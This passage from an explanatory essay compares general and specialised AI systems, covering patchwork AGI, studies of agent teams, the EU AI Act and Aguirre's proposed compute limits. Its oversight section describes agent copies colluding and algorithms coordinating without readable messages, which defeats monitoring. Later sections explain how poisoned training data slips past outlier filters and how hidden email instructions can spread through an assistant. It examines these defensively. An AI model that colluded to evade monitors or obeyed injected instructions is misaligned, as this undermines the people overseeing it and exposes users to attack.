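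Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt such a model to a particular task.

Drexler also conceded that language models considerably weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex to build, though he did not think they refuted it. He now thought general agents would be easier to build than he had previously believed, and he expected people to build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more useful or safer than an equally capable group of agents with limited tasks.

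Drexler's forecast was partly right. AI companies run huge numbers of copies of their models and sell many products, as he expected, but most of these products share a few expensive training runs, which he did not expect. AlphaFold and Stockfish fit his forecast better, because their developers trained them for particular tasks.

The forecast was also hard to prove wrong, because almost any bounded job counts as a service, even the work of an agent built for one task. Ngo complained in 2019 that "service" might be as vague a term as "AGI".

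### Patchwork AGI

Google DeepMind researchers revived Drexler's idea in December 2025, applying it to systems built on language models. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that together could do everything people routinely do, even though no single agent could. Séb Krier, mentioned earlier as a fan of multi-agent systems, co-wrote the paper.

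In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A plans the work and has agent B find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to look for trends, and agent A combines the results.

The agents' abilities can differ because of their training, but also because of their tools, instructions and permissions. The four agents could therefore all be copies of one general model, as long as only agent B can search the web and only agent D can run code.

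A patchwork can form only if the agents can find each other and exchange work. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other make this easier. Tomašev and colleagues think the patchwork could form gradually, as agents acquire new skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a program that is much better at assigning tasks. It might even form without a central planner, if agents buy skills from one another. People could also take part by doing small jobs for the agents, such as physical work.

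The argument for expecting this is mainly economic, since cheaper, specialised agents could take over tasks that do not need the most capable model. But businesses that want cheaper models mostly choose other general ones, according to Ramp's spending figures. Better general models could also do more of the work alone, leaving fewer tasks that need a group.

### When a team beats one agent

The largest controlled comparison of agent teams and single agents had mixed results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the tools and instructions the same and gave the single agent more steps to make up for the team's extra members.

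They tried four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In a centralised team, one agent assigns and checks the others' work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team combines the last two methods. The table shows average success rates across the models.

| Task | One agent | Highest team score reported | Kind of team |
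|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

Financial analysis can be divided well among several agents. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, while a fourth combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and often did not look far enough. This is the same kind of work as in the patchwork example, although a single agent could do some of it.

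In Minecraft crafting, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Independent teams did worst on this task, succeeding only 17% of the time.

Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task, although office work was an exception. This was the most statistically reliable pattern in the study, and it suggests that teams may help less as general models improve. The differences for software and command-line tasks are uncertain because the study included only 20 examples of each.

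### What coordination costs

Larger teams spend much more effort on coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while an independent team took 11.4 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns, T, in a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. These turns resemble the coordination cost, C(n), in Becker and Murphy's model of human specialisation. With a fixed budget, each agent in a larger team also has less left for its own part of the task.

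Teams also achieved less per token. A single agent had 1.6 times as many successes per token as an independent team, about three times as many as a centralised or decentralised one, and five times as many as a hybrid. These ratios are only a rough guide, because they are hard to reconcile with the study's description of the systems as matched for total tokens.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents building applications and found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so a team of eight still used more tokens than a smaller one.

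There is a mathematical reason to expect a loss when agents pass on summaries. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything one agent can read, and M is a message based only on C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of ten pages cannot reveal more about the answer than the ten pages do. A single agent that made perfect use of the pages would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the summary.

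Tran and Kiela tested five designs for teams of agents on questions that require joining several facts, and gave each team the same reasoning budget as a single agent. With 500 tokens of reasoning, the single agent scored 39.0% on average, and the best team, which used debate, scored 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, the debate team led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but the researchers say this is too little for useful reasoning. Teams also looked better with Gemini, partly because a single Gemini agent tended to write less reasoning than its budget allowed. Some of the advantages that other studies report for teams may therefore come from extra computation.

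Real agents use what they read imperfectly, especially when there is a lot of it. Teams may therefore have an advantage on long jobs, where a new agent can start with a short, clear summary. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a proof by Tang and colleagues that a team's relative advantage can grow without limit as a task gets longer. The paper also describes a way to find the point where a team becomes worthwhile. On an account reconciliation task, it measures how a single agent's performance changes as the work goes on, and how much is lost when another agent takes over.

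The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can work. A single agent gets each of its first five steps right 99% of the time, but its accuracy falls by one percentage point after every five steps. In the team, a new agent takes over every five steps and accuracy on each step stays at 99%, but each handover succeeds only 92% of the time.

| Steps in the job | One agent succeeds | Team succeeds |
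|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 83% |
| 15 | 74% | 73% |
| 20 | 60% | 64% |

The team would win on shorter jobs too if handovers were more reliable, but it might never win if the single agent were better at long jobs. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes similar problems in ordinary computer networks, such as conflicting versions of the same data and waiting for the slowest computer.

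None of this directly tests whether separately trained specialists can replace a general model. Most of the teams Kim and colleagues studied were copies of one general model in different roles, so the members had the same knowledge. Such a team can work in parallel or divide up a long text, but it cannot draw on expertise that the single agent lacks.

The researchers also tested 13 teams of mixed models on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. All the models were general ones. Kim and colleagues say future work should test models fine-tuned for particular fields, which would be much closer to what Drexler had in mind.

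### Whether many systems are easier to oversee

Drexler preferred services partly because he thought they would be safer. People can control what information each service receives and can read the messages between services, even if they do not understand what happens inside each one. Services can also compete and check each other's work. Drexler thought collusion would be easy to prevent if the services had different knowledge and roles, and if the ones looking for flaws had no memory of earlier rounds.

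Tomašev and colleagues agree that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, but only with strong safeguards. They propose keeping agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and important infrastructure. The market is also meant to make the agents accountable, which gives it a purpose even if an earlier argument is right that copyable minds would have no need for markets.

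In the financial report, agent C would have to register its role, which would determine the databases it could read. Its identity would be linked to a legal owner, and it might have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. A permanent record would let investigators trace a false revenue figure to the agent that introduced it. If the number of messages rose sharply, an automatic circuit breaker could slow or stop the agents.

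The other safeguards apply outside the market's own rules. Every agent would have to pass safety tests before joining and have a reliable way to be shut down. Monitors would look for groups of agents that were becoming unusually capable, and independent people would have the authority to intervene. Laws would settle who is liable for harm, and insurers would charge more for riskier agents. Many of these measures are not yet fully developed.

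Even with such safeguards, a group can be dangerous in ways that its members are not. Research has found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without messaging each other, so reading agents' messages would not reveal the problem. If agents take too many important actions, people may be unable to check them all. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. And whoever controlled the market's central systems could switch off its safeguards or misuse them.

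Using copies of one model makes some of these problems worse. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies may cooperate more easily because their aims are less likely to conflict, but this could also help them collude. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy fails 20% of the time, and a quarter of the time all copies succeed or fail together. All the copies will then fail together in at least 5% of cases (0.25 × 0.20), however many an operator adds. A checker based on a different model might catch some of these failures.

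Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. A company that chose weaker services for safety could lose business to a competitor that chose more powerful ones.

Some ways of making teams of models more efficient would also make them harder to oversee. Kim and colleagues suggest that models could share their internal activity directly instead of writing messages, which might greatly reduce the overhead of coordination. But people would then lose the readable messages that are one of the main safety advantages of using many systems.

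## The EU AI Act and proposals to allow only narrow systems

Governments can regulate what an AI model is able to do, what people use it for, or both. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does both. One part places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of work. Another part covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, whether the model behind a product is general or specialised.

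### How the Act draws the line

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality and is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct ..." and that developers can build into many different products. The definition doesn't state how much generality is significant. The European Commission thought it impractical to list the tasks, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. Under this test, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

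Developers typically use about 10²³ FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so that would be about 17 trillion tokens. The test focuses on language because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output makes a model as versatile.

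The test is only a first indication, as four of the Commission's own examples show.

| What the model learned to do | Training compute | Passes the test? | General-purpose AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a broad range of text | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Predict text, but without learning a wide range of tasks | 10²² FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribe speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Play chess or video games | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

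The first and third models used the same compute and both produce text, but the transcription model falls outside the definition because it can do only one kind of task well. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP also counts if it is unusually versatile. In difficult cases, the Commission has to judge how general a model is, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

### One pre-training run, one model

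Of the four ways to count models described at the start, the Commission's is closest to counting training runs. It considers a model to begin with the large pre-training run, and it treats anything the same company does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. The chat product with separate medical, chess and chemistry versions would therefore legally be one model. Google's Gemma 3 and the MedGemma version of the same size would apparently also count as one model.

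A company that adapts another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For DeepSeek's larger model, that would be over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than a hospital would need for fine-tuning. A company that passed this limit would still have to document only its own changes. The law therefore adds very little to the cost of making specialised models from a general one.

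### What the developer of a general model must do

Every company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU must write technical documentation and explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it. The company must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk when total training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's larger model used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training by the rule of thumb, so about 3% more training would put it over the threshold.

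A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training starts. It must then test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can seek an exemption by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also apply these duties to a smaller model if it is just as capable.

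However, only a general-purpose AI model can have systemic risk in this sense. This part of the Act does not cover specialised models, no matter how much compute their developers use or how dangerous the models may be.

### High-risk uses and the rules in late 2026

The other main part of the Act covers high-risk uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists several, including recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, can also be high-risk. Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

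Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The duties on general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan's earlier article, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), reported that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before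 these powers began. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The latest change to the Act took effect on 2 December 2026 and bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

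This ban treats specialised and general systems differently. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an app built to make such images is illegal, while a general image model is illegal only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and its developer has not taken adequate steps to prevent this.

### Whether specialised systems carry the heavier burden

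A few months before the Commission published its guidelines, El-Mhamdi and colleagues complained that the Act restricts some specialised systems more than general ones. They point out that nobody would give a general practitioner more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye. They blame lobbying by the companies that make large models.

They have a point about the companies that make the models. From December 2027, a business that sells a small model for ranking job applicants will have all the duties of a supplier of a high-risk system. The developer of a general model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will mostly have to provide documentation and comply with copyright law, even though its model could rank the same applicants.

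The AI Act's high-risk rules apply according to what a system is used for, so a recruitment product is high-risk whether it runs on a small specialised model or a large general one. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) says that draft guidance from the Commission takes into account how much a system actually influences a decision. A company might not escape the rules just because a manager signs off on the system's ranking of candidates.

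General models may still escape regulation more easily in practice. A regulator can easily find a product sold for ranking applicants, but a recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into an ordinary chatbot leaves little public trace. The postponement has reversed the imbalance for now, because developers of general models already have duties under the Act, while most duties for the recruitment product are a year away.

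### Poisoned data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a wider case for specialisation, starting with security. An attacker can poison a model by planting misleading examples in its training data. The usual defence is to remove examples that look very different from the rest, but this works less well as models gain parameters.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each training example pushes each of a model's d parameters by a random amount of typical size 1. A clean example then lies about √d from the average, so a filter has to accept examples at that distance. An attacker can make poisoned examples that push the full distance in one harmful direction. If a share s of the examples are poisoned, they move the average by about s × √d in that direction. The table uses s = 1%.

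| Parameters | Distance of an honest example from the average | Shift caused by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

A better filter would detect that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, but this is harder to check in a model with billions of parameters. The same paper argues that size also makes privacy harder to protect, because the leading method adds noise to every parameter. Models that accept longer inputs also give attackers more room for prompts that bypass their safety rules.

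These arguments count against large models more than against general ones, since a specialised recommendation system with trillions of parameters would be just as exposed. The paper's argument about varied data applies more directly to general models. A developer can check every game in a chess dataset for illegal moves, but a model trained on the open web has to accept text of almost every kind, which makes malicious text much harder to recognise.

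### Permissions and specifications

Specialised systems also fit the old computer security rule of giving each component only the access it needs. For example, if a model answers emails automatically, an attacker can send it one with hidden instructions, and the model may pass the attack on to other people. A component that can only sort messages into folders could not pass it on. But a company can also withhold permissions from a general model, so following the rule does not require training a separate model.

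A component that does one thing is also easier to audit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a standard program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Experts have studied it for decades, and almost all modern software relies on it. A failure in a large integrated service can spread. When foreign attackers broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023, they may have endangered all of its customers, including those who used only some of its services. This risk comes from market concentration as well as generality.

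Finally, they argue that people can specify precisely what a specialised system should do, but not what it means to "answer any question helpfully". A sorting program, for example, must return the same items in the right order. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets such a specification before anyone runs it.

They admit that many specialised tasks, such as translation, drafting emails and recommending videos, are just as hard to specify, partly because people disagree about what a good result is. For these tasks, they suggest specifying who decides. For instance, one system for distributing donated food let donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity vote on the rules. Specialisation therefore makes it possible to specify some tasks, such as extracting a date from an invoice, but a system that only translates would still lack a specification.

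### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes much stricter limits than the EU's. Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and publishes Uuk's newsletter. He thinks that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that governments should allow powerful tools that lack at least one of them. He criticises the EU Act because it is hard to enforce against American companies and does not stop anyone from developing AGI.

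| Property | What makes it strong | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can do long tasks or act in the world with little supervision, or could easily be made to | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4 |
| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks it was not trained for and can learn new ones | GPT-4, the game-playing program MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

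The rules would get stricter with each strong property a system had. Developers could train a system with one without permission, though some uses might require evidence of safety. They would have to register a system with two and have independent experts audit it before release. For a system with all three, the government would have to approve a safety plan before training. Before release, the developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below a set level and include an off switch that nobody could remove.

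Systems with all three properties would therefore not be illegal in themselves. Aguirre expects the requirements, together with heavy liability, to discourage companies from building such systems until they can make them controllable.

### Limits on compute

Aguirre would add two absolute limits on all systems, whatever their properties. No model could be trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The next table compares his limits on training with the EU's thresholds.

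| Training compute | Under the EU Act | Under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | Model that generates language or images probably counts as general-purpose | – |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | Developer must report its compute |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | – | Highest level at which a small model could avoid strict liability |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | – | Banned until governments agree to raise the limit |

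The speed limit is meant to stop systems from thinking much faster than people can follow. Aguirre estimated that GPT-4 needed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text at human speed. He estimated that OpenAI's o3 would need about 10²⁰ to solve visual puzzles as quickly as a person, because it reasoned so much for each answer.

His enforcement system relies on the few companies that make advanced AI chips. Each chip could carry a secret key for signing messages, and it could stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its permission. Signed replies could also reveal roughly where the chip is. If a reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. The United States and China would first have to agree to the limits, and an international agency would then check that everyone kept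 to them.

### Who pays for harm

Companies usually have to pay for harm only if someone can show that they were at fault. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that are strong in all three properties, so a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. Courts already apply this standard to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several. Everyone responsible for the system would be liable and would have to settle among themselves who pays what.

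Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could order a company to stop training a dangerous system.

A company could return to the ordinary rules by showing that its system is weak, passive or "narrow", which Aguirre defines as having a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. It could also qualify by showing that the system used little compute or is reliably safe. These exemptions would give companies a financial reason to build specialised tools without requiring them to.

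### Measuring the wrong thing

Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of danger. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in five years. He says the agency could lower the limit, and accepts that rules based on models' abilities may eventually have to replace the limit. But a lower limit would affect many more companies, and a cluster small enough to escape notice could do more each year.

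The three properties are harder to measure than compute. Aguirre admits that improving one tends to improve the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. He suggests training models to plan badly or to avoid questions about how to act.

Newer models can quickly move into a different one of Aguirre's categories. His table lists GPT-4 as strong only in generality, but GPT-6 Astra, which proved open mathematical conjectures when given up to 72 hours for each, looks strong in all three properties. If it is, a rule that Aguirre intended for future systems would already apply to a product that people use for office work.

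### Adapted models and joined systems

A legal assistant made by fine-tuning a general model may answer only legal questions, but its parameters still hold most of what the general model learned, and a user might be able to access it. Aguirre's exemption is for systems designed and trained for a limited range of tasks, so this assistant would probably not qualify as "narrow". The company could still claim an exemption on the grounds that the assistant is passive or used little compute.

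He also counts a teacher model's training compute toward the total of any model distilled from it, so a developer could not avoid the limit by distilling a large model into a small one. If training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, every student trained on its answers would be over the limit, however small it was.

Specialised systems could also become general when someone connects them, as in the "patchwork" form of AGI. Aguirre would permit such combinations if people can follow what the parts exchange and keep control of the whole, and he cites Drexler's services as an example. The compute counted for an answer would include the training of every model that contributed to it, so an answer that drew on 20 models, each trained separately with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would count as 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and exceed the limit.

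This method counts each computation only once, so 20 adapters on a shared base model would add almost nothing to that model's total. A rule meant to encourage specialised tools would therefore favour one general model with many adaptations over many models trained separately.

The compute count also stops wherever a person has significantly changed what passes between systems. This exception is reasonable, since otherwise a researcher who read an AI summary would have to count the compute used to produce it. But a company could exploit the exception by having employees edit each output before it reaches the next system, and regulators would have to decide how much editing is significant.

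### Dangerous specialised systems

A specialised system can be dangerous without being general or autonomous. A biological design tool, for example, might propose new proteins for medicines but also help someone make a toxin or a more infectious virus. Aguirre thinks a related system, an expert AI for virology, should probably face stricter rules than its lack of breadth and autonomy would suggest.

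The limits on compute would not apply to a model like AlphaFold. Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is 5 million times below his limit and 500 times below the level at which the EU starts to suspect that a model is general-purpose. A tool that could only design proteins would also fall outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, and it fits none of the high-risk fields listed above.

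Rules for particular subjects could fill this gap, and Aguirre would add them to his tiers. Developers of a general model could also filter hazardous biology out of its training data. A tool for designing viruses needs that knowledge to work, so its developer would instead have to control who can use it.

### What a limit would cost

Aguirre thinks people could get almost everything they want from AI without AGI. Human scientists with good tools could still develop medicines and study nuclear physics. With a fixed compute budget, he expects developers to use perhaps half for general training and the rest for a smaller range of tasks, which might produce expert specialised ability backed by fairly good general knowledge. But he says some apparently specialised tasks, such as driving, need a lot of general knowledge, because a car has to cope safely with almost anything that can happen on a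 road.

Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would arrive later and calls this "a real cost". He replies that if people wait until they can build AGI safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas a mistake could be permanent. This argument is weaker for people who are seriously ill now, since many of them would die during the delay. Aguirre would have to argue that the risk of a disaster is large enough to outweigh their loss.

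The loss would be smaller if models below the limit could do most of the useful work. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4 and other models of its time, with further fine-tuning, could support 20 or 30 years of rapid economic growth without any larger models. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow about 50 times as much training compute as Aguirre estimates GPT-4 used.
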